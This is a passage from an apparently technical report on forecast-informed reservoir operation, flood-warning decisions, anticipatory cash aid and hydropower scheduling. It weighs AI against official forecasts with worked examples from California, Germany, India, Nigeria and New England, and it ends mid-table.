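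The tolerance rises with lead time because the forecast becomes less certain and the operator will have more chances to respond. If one member in three shows trouble a week away, tomorrow's forecast may no longer show it, but if the trouble is only a day away, there is hardly any time left to release water. The operator makes the current release and recalculates when the next forecast arrives, so a release planned for day five may never happen.

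Delaney's original version expresses the same idea in terms of risk. For each of the next 15 days, it counts how many of the 61 ensemble members show storage exceeding 111,000 acre-feet if the dam releases nothing. If the share is above the tolerance on any day, it calculates the release needed to bring the share down to the tolerance. For 8 February 1986, shortly before the largest flood in the test period, that release was 1,940 cubic feet per second (55 cubic metres per second). CW3E reports that over 26 simulated years, EFO raised median storage on 10 May by 33% without a marked change in downstream flooding.

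### A worked release at Lake McClure

The Department of Water Resources applied the method to Lake McClure, a reservoir on California's Merced River, using the flood of January 1997 recalculated for a climate 2°C warmer. The department allowed 60,000 acre-feet of extra storage, about 17% of the flood space, because the river can carry that much away in five days at 6,000 cubic feet per second.

| Lead time (days) | Risk tolerance | Excess water if nothing is released (acre-feet) | Release (cubic feet per second) |
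|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 18,400 | 4,650 |
| 3 | 20% | 40,300 | 6,767 |
| 4 | 30% | 72,400 | 9,126 |
| 5 | 40% | 85,400 | 8,614 |
| 6 | 50% | 97,000 | 8,149 |
| 7 | 50% | 116,500 | 8,390 |

The largest release is for day four, so the method calls for 9,126 cubic feet per second (258 cubic metres per second). An operator who looked only one day ahead would have released nothing. Looking further ahead doesn't always raise the release. The day-five release is smaller because the excess, which is the release multiplied by the lead time, grows by only about 13,000 acre-feet from day four, and the formula spreads it over one more day.

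The river channel can carry only 6,000 cubic feet per second, so the operator could release no more than that. Over four days, the shortfall of 3,126 cubic feet per second adds up to about 24,800 acre-feet. If the inflow matched the forecast behind the day-four figure, the lake would end up above the limit by that amount, and the chance of exceeding the limit would be higher than the accepted 30%. The remaining flood space, roughly 290,000 acre-feet, would have to hold the excess.

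The channel limit also makes the release less sensitive to the forecast. The calculated releases from day three onwards are all above 6,000, so the operator would release 6,000 even if the day-four figure were a third too high. In this case the forecast only has to show that a lot of water is coming. A more accurate forecast would help most a few days earlier, when the operator had to decide whether to start releasing water.

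These draft results rely on synthetic forecasts, which the department generated with a statistical model of past errors fitted to the official ensemble's average forecasts from 2013 to 2022. It plans to use the full ensemble instead, and to study further how much extra space and risk each reservoir should accept. The department also found that a forecast error can affect operations for the rest of a flood, and that being able to release more water reduces the problem. It therefore plans to send some of the release to sites where the water can soak into the ground and refill aquifers.

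### How much risk to accept

Someone has to choose the risk tolerance curve, which sets the balance between water supply and flooding, because a forecast can't determine whether a 30% risk on day four is acceptable. An illustrative curve elsewhere in the Lake McClure presentation allows no risk for the first two days but an 80% risk on day seven.

Delaney, Hartman and colleagues used simulation to choose a curve for Lake Mendocino, as described in the technical supplement to the EFO paper. They tested more than 1,000 candidates on 16 years of hindcasts, then tried the best one on the other ten years. A curve scored higher if it left more water in storage in spring and less water above flood stage, but it scored zero if any water flowed over the emergency spillway. They did this five times with different years, and the same curve came out best in three of the five trials.

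The most important exception is the trial whose 16 years left out the 1986 flood. It produced a very different curve, which let the reservoir spill when Delaney and colleagues tested it on the years that included that flood. They conclude that even their final curve is "likely overfitted", meaning it fits the floods in the record too closely to be reliable for others.

Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness at a larger scale in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*. They designed simplified EFO rules for 14 reservoirs in California's Central Valley, using official ensemble forecasts from 2013 to 2023. The rules raised average storage by 8.1% of capacity, or about 1.1 million acre-feet in all.

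Most of that gain came from raising the storage limit in a decade with few large floods, not from the forecasts. A rule that raised the limit and ignored forecasts stored nearly as much water, but it forced operators to release water at the maximum safe rate more often. The forecasts mainly reduced the danger created by the higher limit, by letting operators spread releases over several days before a flood.

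Taylor and colleagues then redesigned the rules repeatedly, each time leaving out one year and testing the rules on it. Releases exceeded the safe maximum at three of the 14 reservoirs, on 20 days in total, only one of which was at Lake McClure. Every failure happened when a flood arrived while the reservoir was still nearly full from the previous one. The failures disappeared when the researchers lowered the storage limits to allow for larger floods from before 2013. This reduced average storage by only 4%, which looks worthwhile for most dams.

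Their study also gives some evidence of how much a better AI forecast would help. Replacing the official forecasts with perfect ones added little storage, and reservoirs with more accurate forecasts didn't gain significantly more. But perfect forecasts did further reduce the number of very large releases, and accuracy might matter more in a wetter decade.

At Prado Dam in southern California, forecast accuracy seems to matter more for water supply. In *Accounting for Uncertainty of Ensemble Streamflow Predictions in the Operations of Prado*, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues simulated letting the dam hold stormwater to a higher level for refilling groundwater. With real forecasts, the average amount of water reaching the aquifer rose by 5%. Perfect forecasts gave a larger increase because operators didn't release water for storms that never came.

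The Prado simulations also show that FIRO can move risk from one group of people to another. In an artificial 200-year flood, water went over the spillway under the present rules but not under EFO. However, a small airport inside the reservoir's flood space flooded more often under EFO than under the present rules. The researchers gave the airport its own storage limit and risk tolerance curve, and had the model use whichever limit required the larger release. The airport still flooded, but less than when the level was raised without forecasts.

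### Replacing the official ensemble with an AI ensemble

The EFO calculation works with any ensemble, so an operator could use one from an AI model. However, the AI ensemble's spread may be too narrow, which would cause the calculation to underestimate the risk.

Suppose a reservoir has room for 35,000 acre-feet below its limit, the median forecast inflow for the next two days is 40,000, and the operator's risk curve allows a 10% chance of exceeding the limit at two days. In a calibrated ensemble, 10% of members are above 52,800 acre-feet, so the operator needs to release about 4,500 cubic feet per second over the two days. In an AI ensemble with the same median but half the spread, 10% of members are above 46,400, which gives a release of about 2,900. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the smaller release leaves a 26% chance of exceeding the limit, although the display shows 10%.

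How much a narrow ensemble matters depends on the tolerance. At 50% the method uses the median, so a narrow ensemble gives the same release as a calibrated one unless it consistently forecasts too much or too little inflow. With a curve like Lake McClure's, a tester should therefore check the wettest members most carefully for the first few days and the middle of the ensemble for days six and seven. The number of members also matters. In ECMWF's 51-member AI ensemble, 3% is about one and a half members, so a single unusual forecast can determine the release.

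The official ensemble isn't perfectly calibrated either. Delaney and colleagues found that Lake Mendocino's winter inflows too often exceeded most of the ensemble's forecasts, especially in the first six days. The forecasts were better for large storms, and those for the largest storms passed a statistical test of calibration from day four onwards, though their spread may have been too narrow in the first three days. An AI ensemble could be better calibrated. The AI weather ensembles discussed earlier missed fewer records than the physics-based one in the 2022 heat, but that result may not apply to river flow, and the forecasts from Google's version 2 varied less than the real rivers did.

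The designers fitted the risk tolerance curve to one ensemble, so a different ensemble needs its curve refitted, using long hindcasts that include several large floods. This is difficult with AI models because the years with the best records are usually in their training data. Developers can't fairly test a model on the 1986 flood if they trained it on the weather of February 1986. They would have to retrain it without that year, as Taylor and colleagues did with their operating rules.

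Comparing the two ensembles may also understate the skill of the official forecast, because its hindcasts are produced automatically, while in live operation a forecaster first corrects the model's state. An AI model that is slightly more accurate than the hindcasts may therefore be less accurate than the live forecast. Lake Mendocino's forecasts come from the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters did better than AI models up to four days ahead in the comparison by Tran and colleagues. That is a good reason to keep the official forecast there for now.

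The manual for Lake Mendocino may not allow operators to substitute an AI forecast for the official one. The Corps's notice specifies the National Weather Service's deterministic forecast, and an AI ensemble from a private company or a European agency is neither deterministic nor from the Weather Service. An operator could probably still consult one when deciding whether to use the extra space, since that decision is discretionary, and Sonoma Water could use one in its recommendations. But storing water because of an AI forecast when the official forecast favors releasing it would depart from the manual, which requires approval. The Bureau of Reclamation, which is testing the AI forecast HydroForecast at its own dams, is writing separate guidance on forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO).

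The Weather Service could also make a less visible change by replacing its river model with an AI model while still issuing a five-day forecast. The notice's wording would seem to cover the new forecast without a revision to the manual, and the Corps would then be running the dam on a forecast that nobody had tested with the dam's operating rules. A sensible manual would require new hindcasts whenever the forecasting model changes substantially.

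### Rules that work in many possible futures

EFO treats the ensemble's probabilities as correct. In *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that operators often can't know whether the probabilities are correct, and that the best rule for one set of probabilities may do badly if those are wrong. They propose looking for a rule that performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

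Analysts would simulate a proposed rule in perhaps thousands of futures with different storms, soils and forecast errors, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. In each future, they would measure the rule's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available rule.

Suppose a bold rule loses nothing if no flood comes but 40 units if one does, while a cautious rule loses 6 units, in lost water, without a flood and 10 with one. The bold rule's greatest regret is 30 and the cautious rule's is 6. The bold rule has the lower average loss when the chance of a flood is below about 17%. If the ensemble puts the chance at 10%, the bold rule looks better. If the ensemble is too narrow and the true chance is 26%, as in the example above, the cautious rule is clearly better. An operator who knows the 17% figure can ask whether the forecast is reliable enough to rule out a chance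 that high, which is easier than establishing the exact probability.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest switching between rules during a storm. They sketch four sets of rules, one for each combination of wet or dry ground and more or less dangerous storm type, with thresholds for switching between them. Because full simulations take too long to run during a flood, analysts could run them in advance and train a machine learning model on the results to estimate the regret of each option in the current situation.

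This is a proposal, and Wilson and colleagues found no previous use of such switching plans in reservoir operations. Planners have mostly used these methods for decisions over decades, such as protecting the Thames estuary from rising seas. Switching would also rely partly on forecasts, since somebody has to recognise the type of storm, and each threshold adds a point where a small error can have a large effect. Part of the paper draws on discussions with Seqwater, the agency that runs Australia's Wivenhoe Dam, whose releases in a 2011 flood led to years of litigation.

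The stress tests are the more useful part, and reservoir engineers already do some of them. Jasperse and colleagues tested their rules on back-to-back storms as well as the artificial floods, and the lower storage limits in the 14-reservoir study follow the same principle. An operator considering an AI forecast could add scenarios in which the forecast is 30% too low, a day late or missing, and check whether the rule still avoids the worst outcomes.

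### Ningbo's five-minute advice

Ningbo's AI system treats the city's 16 main flood-control reservoirs as a group and updates its release advice every five minutes. According to Global Times, a digital twin, a computer model updated with live measurements, shows dispatchers which reservoirs are nearly full and which still have room. Dispatchers can then hold water back in one valley while another drains, which rules written for single dams don't provide for.

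Refreshing the advice every five minutes lets the system respond to measured water levels, which is valuable when a storm is heavier than expected, but it doesn't improve the rain forecast, since new weather forecasts usually arrive only every few hours. An operator also can't follow every small change. At Lake Mendocino, limits on how quickly the release may rise or fall protect young fish from being stranded, and people downstream need time to get out of the way. If the advice changed every five minutes, operators would need a minimum change, like the 3,000-acre-foot margin in the Lake Mendocino rule, before moving a gate.

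The system's speed might be more useful for handling uncertainty. With each run taking ten seconds instead of ten minutes, running 51 ensemble members one after another would take eight and a half minutes instead of eight and a half hours. Ningbo's dispatchers could therefore see a release for every member and choose among them by an agreed risk tolerance, as in EFO. The state-media account mentions neither an ensemble nor a risk tolerance, and gives no results from past floods. Jiang Yutian, a director at the institute that spoke for the project, describes the software as continuously calculating a "balance point" between too much water and too little. That point depends on how much flood risk the city accepts to save a given amount of water, and on what the water is worth for supply or power. Dispatchers need to know which assumptions about both are built into the software before they can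 judge its advice.

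## Deciding when to issue a flood warning

A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of flooding still has to decide whether to warn people. That decision depends on what a warning costs, how much loss it prevents and how many people act on it, so two officials with the same forecast can reasonably make different choices.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs a town *C* whether or not the flood comes, and that an unprepared town loses *L* if it does. If the probability of a flood is *p*, staying silent costs *pL* on average. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

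*p* > *C* / *L*

If moving cars, shop stock and hospital patients costs $50,000 and saves $1 million in a flood, officials should warn at any probability above 5%. About 19 of 20 warnings just above that threshold will be false alarms, but they are still worth issuing. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If floods follow 10% of the forecasts that give a 4% chance, officials will not warn when they should.

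The same reasoning applies when comparing two systems that give only a yes or a no. Suppose 10 floods occur, each warning costs 1, and each missed flood costs *L*.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Floods caught | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms | 21 | 0 |
| Cost of warnings | 30 | 5 |
| Loss from missed floods | *L* | 5*L* |
| Total | 30 + *L* | 5 + 5*L* |
| F1 score | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If a missed flood costs *L* times as much as a warning, System A costs 30 + *L* and System B costs 5 + 5*L*, so A is cheaper when *L* exceeds 6.25. A issues 25 more warnings than B and catches four more floods, so 16% of the extra warnings are right, which equals 1/*L* at the break-even point. When *L* is 50, A costs as much as 80 warnings and B as much as 255. B has the higher F1 score whatever the value of *L*, which is a good reason not to choose a warning system by its F1 score.

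*L* is hard to estimate when it includes deaths, and the people who bear the cost of a warning may not be the ones it protects. The rule also assumes that the warning must be issued now or not at all. A new forecast may arrive in six hours, and waiting for it could avoid a false alarm. But if it arrives at 11 p.m., many of the people who need the warning will be asleep.

### Warnings that prevent only part of the loss

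The example assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss, but people cannot move their houses. If a warning prevents a share *a* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C* / (*aL*), and System A is cheaper only when *L* exceeds 6.25 / *a*. Google researchers Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) write in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that 12 hours' notice can reduce flash-flood damage by 60%. If *a* is 0.6, *L* must exceed about 10. If only half the households hear the warning and half of those act on it, *a* falls to 0.15 and *L* must exceed about 42.

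False alarms might lower *a* further, because people may learn to ignore warnings. Suppose B's warnings still prevent 60% of the loss in a flood, but A's prevent only a third because of its many false alarms. A then prevents a third of the loss in each of nine floods, and B prevents 60% in each of five, so the totals are equal. B issues 25 fewer warnings, so A is never the better choice.

How strongly people react to false alarms is uncertain, and the best-known evidence comes from tornadoes and hurricanes in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found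 that an earlier false alarm made little difference to whether people evacuated. Hurricane evacuees can see on television that the storm turned away, so they may be more forgiving than people who get a flood warning on their phones and then see no flood.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms lowered compliance somewhat, but telling people the probability improved their decisions more than cutting false alarms did. None of this suggests an effect large enough to cancel System A's advantage. If false alarms reduced A's share from 60% to 50%, the break-even value of *L* would rise from about 10 to about 17, and many floods cost far more than 17 times as much as a warning.

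### Google's urban flash-flood forecasts

In March 2026 Google added urban flash floods to Flood Hub. Google had trained its river model on gauge readings, but flash floods can happen far from any gauge, and no global record of them existed, so the company built one from news reports. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how software collects news articles about floods, written in 80 languages, and translates them into English. Gemini, Google's language model, then separates reports of real floods from warnings and policy debates, converts phrases such as "last Tuesday" into dates, and identifies the neighbourhood or street.

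The resulting dataset, Groundsource, has 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries since 2000. In a sample that staff checked by hand, 60% of the records had both the right place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for example within a day of the flood's reported peak. Groundsource contained 85% to 100% of the severe floods listed from 2020 to 2026 by GDACS, a disaster-monitoring service of the United Nations and the European Commission.

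The forecasting model is another LSTM. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, it uses the past seven days of weather and a 24-hour weather forecast to estimate the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours within a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. It covers only squares with more than about 40,000 people. A flood in a few streets counts for the whole square, so the probability for any one home is much lower. If the square has a 50% chance of a flood and a typical flood reaches 2% of its homes, the chance for a home is 1%. A city could put pumps and rescue crews on standby after such a forecast, but a family would seldom have reason to leave.

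Google published the model's precision and recall only as coloured maps of countries, with a colour scale that stops at 50%. Zlydenko and Cohen report that the scores in South America and Southeast Asia match those in the richest countries. For comparison, they converted the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings to Google's large squares and 24-hour periods, and estimated that the warnings have a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. Weather Service forecasters issue warnings for smaller areas and shorter times, often once radar shows the rain, so the 22% doesn't measure how often Americans get a warning in time.

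The two scores also come from different lists of floods. Google calculated precision from Groundsource and recall from GDACS, which mostly records high-impact disasters. The scores therefore can't be combined into a count of hits, misses and false alarms like the one for Systems A and B.

Floods that no newspaper reported make the measured precision too low. If 60 of 100 alerts are followed by real floods but the press covers only half of those floods, the measured precision is 30% instead of 60%. Google's staff checked 100 alerts on each continent and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, but the company gives no corrected figure. The error also varies by country. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) notes that how intensely floods are reported differs between nations and that the information available doesn't always match a flood's size. Differences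 between countries on Google's precision map therefore partly reflect differences in press coverage.

Training on the same reports may cause a more serious problem, because the model learns to treat unreported floods as days without a flood. In a region where the press reports half of all floods, a true chance of 20% would tend to appear as 10%. A city that acts at 15% would then do nothing, and a test against news reports wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that the dataset favours recent events and places that are populous or well covered by the news. A city with its own record of flooded streets or emergency calls could check the model's probabilities against that record.

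The model leaves out dam and levee failures, so Flood Hub could show a low flash-flood risk for a town while the dam upstream was failing. The town therefore needs an alarm directly from the dam's operator.

### Getting alerts to people in Bihar

The largest field trial of Google's river alerts is in Bihar, a flood-prone state in northern India. A 2019 survey of 81 villages there found that only about one person in five used a smartphone, according to the research network J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a design covering 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages. Android phones receive Google's alerts in all 319, and in 160 chosen at random, trained volunteers also pass the alerts on by loudspeaker,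 phone calls, text messages and door-to-door visits.

IDinsight, which ran the 2023 survey, reports early results in *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025).

| Compared with phone alerts alone | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
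| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages imply that households without volunteers received less than one alert per season on average. Households with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 less on treating injuries. Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers were less likely to borrow money or mortgage their assets. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe flood season.

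Those savings are surprisingly large for three or four extra alerts, and the final results aren't out yet. The volunteers also did outreach work, which may have improved people's health in other ways. The finding that volunteers get alerts to more people in time is easier to believe because the effect is more direct. Both groups had Google's forecasts, so the trial can't show whether those forecasts are better than the official ones, or better than none.

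### Paying people before the flood

A warning is of limited use to people who can't afford to act on it. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes research in Nigeria's Kogi State that found many households heard flood warnings and took the risk seriously but lacked the means to move their belongings or leave. Cash payments triggered by forecasts are meant to solve that problem.

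The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials that paid all recipients in each country the same amount, but at different times. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) studied 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh, all of which received flood warnings. In Bangladesh, the early group received $41 two days before the peak, and the late group received it a month after. In Nepal, the early payments of $115 began two days after the peak, despite the forecast, and the late payments began about six weeks after it.

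A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had its money, the share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher in that group, and its members were less depressed and more satisfied with life. That is partly a comparison of people who had cash with people who didn't. A later comparison, after both groups had been paid, is more informative. The late group had caught up but not moved ahead, so the early group had gained some weeks of better food and mental health without being worse off afterwards.

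The International Rescue Committee ran a similar trial in Nigeria's Adamawa State in 2022, with 1,450 households and a larger payment of $400. *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that households paid in July were more likely to harvest early, store food or evacuate than those paid in November, and they invested more in livestock and farm equipment. By December the two groups had similar diets. About 94% of both had acceptable food security, up from just over a third in spring, but this rise can't all be attributed to the cash, because there was no unpaid group and the seasons had changed.

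*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared early cash with no cash during Bangladesh's severe floods of 2020. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, sent money to 23,434 households around the flood's peak. Recipients were 62% less likely than comparison households to later recall going a whole day without eating. The comparison households were on the same aid lists but had no working account with the only mobile-payment company WFP used. Who had an account wasn't random, so unobserved differences between the groups could explain part of the effect.

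In 2020, WFP applied the cost-loss idea in its trigger, which had two steps. If a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood, cheap preparations began, such as phoning households to check their details. WFP released the money only when a five-day forecast crossed a set water level.

None of these triggers used an AI river model. Those in Nepal and Bangladesh relied on GloFAS and national forecasts, and the Nigerian one used a local monitoring platform. The trials also used preselected recipients and measured what happened when a flood came, so they don't show how much a more accurate forecast would help. A false trigger is less wasteful than a false evacuation, since poor families still benefit from the payment, but the agency may have no money left for the next flood.

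AI forecasts have since become part of such triggers, but the evidence on results is weaker. GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts in Kogi in 2024. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) claims in its summary that more than 4,600 people received $105 before the peak, but its timeline shows that only 3,250 did. Identity checks delayed payment to another 1,400 until three days after the peak. The share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%, but they had also received a second payment of $210, and there was no comparison group.

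In September 2025 a forecast triggered the release of $7 million for Adamawa under a plan that drew on both GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). The World Food Programme (WFP) delivered cash for more than 83,500 people within 72 hours, and the flood came as predicted. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes the trigger to a GloFAS forecast, so it is unclear whether Google's model made any difference. One correct trigger isn't enough to estimate how often the plan would release money for a flood that didn't come. The early aid covered four local government areas, while floods hit 112 across the region, as WFP reported at the time.

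Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes a larger GiveDirectly trial that was planned for Bangladesh in 2026. It would cover more than 100,000 families and use Google's forecasts, checked against official river gauges. Some families would receive $85 before a flood, some the same amount afterwards, some only a warning, and some nothing. The warning-only group matters most here because its results could show how much a forecast alone helps people.

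### The Ahr valley in July 2021

A forecast can do little if nobody acts on it, as a flood in western Germany showed. On the night of 14 July 2021, the River Ahr rose far above its previous record and about 135 people died in the valley. A Rhineland-Palatinate state parliament committee of inquiry investigated for nearly three years.

The European Flood Awareness System, the European counterpart of GloFAS, began notifying authorities of flood risk in the Rhine basin on 10 July. On the afternoon of the 14th, the state environment office forecast a level of more than five metres at Altenahr, where the record was 3.71 metres. In the early evening it lowered the forecast to about four metres, then raised it to nearly seven. The district authority didn't order people near the river to leave until shortly after 11 p.m., when the water had already destroyed much of the upper valley.

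A steadier forecast might have helped, since the temporary drop came just when officials had to decide. But even the lowest of those three forecasts was above the record. With lives at stake and a very low ratio of cost to loss, any of them justified a warning. By late evening, it was clear even without a model that a disaster was moving downstream. Twelve residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, near the river's mouth, drowned hours after the flood had hit the villages upstream.

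The problems arose in turning the forecast into warnings and action. A fire crew can't tell from a predicted water level at one gauge which houses will flood, and the official flood maps left out the valley's great floods of 1804 and 1910. Germany also had no system for sending an alert to every phone in an area until 2023. A district can fix some of these problems in advance by deciding which forecast level triggers which action, who gives the order at night, and who takes over if that person can't be reached. An AI model that predicted seven metres by noon would have given the district more time, but the district would still have had to act on the forecast.

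### Official and private warnings

The law on who may issue a flood warning varies between countries. In Germany, the national weather service warns of heavy rain, state flood centres warn of high rivers, and local authorities order evacuations. Japan's Meteorological Service Act forbids anyone but the Japan Meteorological Agency from issuing flood warnings, with limited exceptions. Elsewhere, a company can often publish a forecast or send a phone notification, but it can't order anyone to leave.

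A company's notification may look just like an official warning on a phone. If no official warning comes with it, people may call an emergency service that knows nothing about it. It is probably more dangerous if Flood Hub shows a normal river while officials order an evacuation because of a dam release that Google's model doesn't include, since some families might stay. The two sources can also disagree without either forecast being wrong, because they use different warning levels.

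One solution is for officials to confirm a forecast before anyone acts on it. In Nigeria in 2025, the government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed flood forecasts that reached the threshold (Anticipation Hub, 2025), but the review afterwards recommended clearer roles in producing and spreading warnings. Confirmation also takes time, which is a bigger problem for a flash flood than for a river that rises over several days.

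Another option is for the official service to run the AI model itself. Google released the software behind its river model in June 2026 so that national services could train it on their own data (Nearing and Cohen, 2026, *The next chapter in flood resilience*). The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested it and connected it to Delft-FEWS, software that many flood forecasters already use. Google reports that the forecasts were about as good as those of the traditional, locally calibrated models. That is a modest result, but running the AI model themselves lets Czech forecasters compare the two models privately and issue one warning to the public.

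## Scheduling hydropower and running the grid with AI forecasts

A hydropower dispatcher decides when a station should generate. Generating now uses water that could produce power to sell at a higher price this evening, but if the dispatcher waits, the reservoir may overflow and the water may be lost over the spillway. The choice depends on forecasts of inflow and price, and AI now supplies some of both to power companies and the operators of the grids they sell into.

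### The value of stored water

A cubic metre of water falling 100 metres through an efficient turbine generates about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, so a megawatt-hour takes roughly 4,100 cubic metres. Suppose that much water would earn $40 now and $70 this evening, and that a flood before then would force the operator to spill it. If the probability of the flood is *p*, keeping the water earns on average

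70 × (1 − *p*)

This is less than 40 when *p* exceeds 1 − 40/70, or about 43%. Above that probability, the dispatcher should generate now.

If a forecast gives a 30% chance of the flood, keeping the water appears to be worth $49, so the dispatcher waits. But if the true chance is 50%, waiting earns only $35 on average, $5 less than generating now. If the true chance is 40%, the forecast is still too low, but the error costs nothing because waiting is the better choice. The threshold for running the turbines also depends on prices. If power sold for $60 now, it would be only 14%.

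An error in the price forecast can do the same damage. With a 30% chance of a flood, waiting pays only if the evening price is above $57. A dispatcher who expects $70 and gets $50 would have done better to generate right away, however good the inflow forecast was.

Stored water also earns money only if a turbine is free to use it. A 10-megawatt station can sell at most 40 megawatt-hours during four evening hours at $70 per megawatt-hour. It has to sell the next megawatt-hour at $40, and once it is running around the clock, any more water will spill. The value of one extra unit of water therefore falls from $70 to $40 to nothing as the reservoir fills. Engineers call this the water value, and it explains why dispatchers run turbines through low-priced hours before a storm.

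Running the turbines before a flood also frees some space in the reservoir, but often not much. At Alto Lindoso, Portugal's largest hydropower station, the turbines can pass 240 cubic metres per second and the spillway 2,500, according to *Integrating Explicit Dam Release Prediction into Fluvial Forecasting Systems* (2025).

### From forecasts to a bid

Great River Hydro, New England's largest conventional hydropower company, still schedules generation on its rivers with an Excel spreadsheet, according to *Flow Forecasting on New England’s Great River Hydro (CRADA 549)* (Bracken, Son and colleagues, 2026). Each day, staff enter gauge readings, past flows and flow forecasts based on those of the regional River Forecast Center. They also enter the availability and efficiency of the turbines and a forecast of hourly prices, which they check against recent similar days. They then follow seasonal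 rule curves to produce an hourly plan for the whole river, which the company offers in the day-ahead market of ISO New England, the regional grid operator.

The market then pays for the plan and settles any departure from it separately:

revenue = generation bid × day-ahead price + (actual generation − generation bid) × real-time price

Suppose the company sells 100 megawatt-hours in the day-ahead market at $50 each, but the river brings only enough water to generate 80. If the real-time price is $90 per megawatt-hour, the company pays $1,800 for the missing 20 and ends up with $3,200. With an accurate forecast, it would have sold 80 and earned $4,000. If the real-time price were $30, it would end up with $4,400, more than with an accurate forecast. But a company can't count on a low real-time price, especially in a region with a lot of hydropower. If several producers rely on the same inflow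 forecast and it is too high, they will all be short at once, which tends to push the real-time price up.

Wind, solar and demand forecasts affect a company like this mostly through the price of electricity, but elsewhere schedulers use them directly. If a company has promised the grid 1,000 megawatts and expects 400 from solar and 200 from wind, it needs 400 from hydropower. If clouds cut the solar output to 250, the hydropower stations have to supply 550, so the dispatcher needs spare turbines as well as water in the reservoir.

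### Optimisation and machine learning

A spreadsheet becomes awkward when several dams share a river, because the water one station releases is the next station's inflow a few hours later. Optimisation software searches for the most profitable schedule that obeys the physical and legal limits. In the formulation that Bracken and colleagues set out for Great River Hydro, each reservoir follows the storage equation, extended for a chain of dams:

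storage next hour = storage now + local inflow − turbine flow − spill + water arriving from upstream

The software also has to stay within limits on storage, turbine flow, spill and how quickly output may rise or fall. It would plan in three stages, using a forecast for the next seven to ten days to decide how much water to have ready for periods when electricity prices are high, a day-ahead forecast to set the hourly bids, and a short-range forecast to guide corrections during the day. New England doesn't yet have a market for commitments seven to ten days ahead, but may introduce one.

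Linear programming solves such problems when straight lines describe the relationships well enough, and mixed-integer programming adds decisions to switch a turbine on or off. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the period to find the water value at each storage level. These methods can all use a single inflow forecast, but that leaves out part of the risk. If a reservoir has room for 100 units of water and the inflow is equally likely to be 60 or 140, a schedule based on the average of 100 includes no spill, but 40 units will spill half the time, an average loss of 20. Stochastic optimisation accounts for this risk by choosing a schedule that does well on average across many scenarios, such as the members of an ensemble. The company still has to bid one fixed quantity for each hour, so Bracken and colleagues think improving deterministic forecasts is worthwhile too.

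Machine learning mainly supplies the forecasts that go into these calculations. *AI-Enhanced Hydropower Systems* proposes going further and using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error how to balance a dam's several purposes. The trials would have to take place in a simulator, so the learned rules would only be as good as the simulated floods, prices and fish limits. Optimisation software, by contrast, has the limits written into it, so an engineer can check them.

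At the Yalong River base in Sichuan, an AI model that state media called a "commander" combines weather, river, equipment and grid data to produce several schedules within minutes. Professional staff make the final decision, according to technical lead Zhou Yu in Xinhua's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026). On days with strong sun and wind, the model recommends less hydropower, which saves water for when the weather changes. In the flood season, this advice conflicts with the calculation above, since water saved on a sunny day earns nothing if it spills a week later.

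### What better forecasts have earned

In the most useful independent trial, Bracken and colleagues compared three live forecasts at three of Great River Hydro's dams on the Connecticut River from July 2023 to May 2025. Two were commercial forecasts, one from an AI model and one from a traditional rainfall-runoff model. The third was the company's own, which combined the River Forecast Center's forecast with calculations of how water moves downstream and the operators' judgement. The table gives the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for the next day's inflow, where 1 is perfect, and, in brackets, how far the forecast was too high or too low on average.

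| Forecast | Wilder | Bellows Falls | Vernon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, AI | 0.83 (0%) | 0.91 (+1%) | 0.89 (+2%) |
| Commercial, traditional | 0.72 (−8%) | 0.55 (0%) | 0.81 (−11%) |
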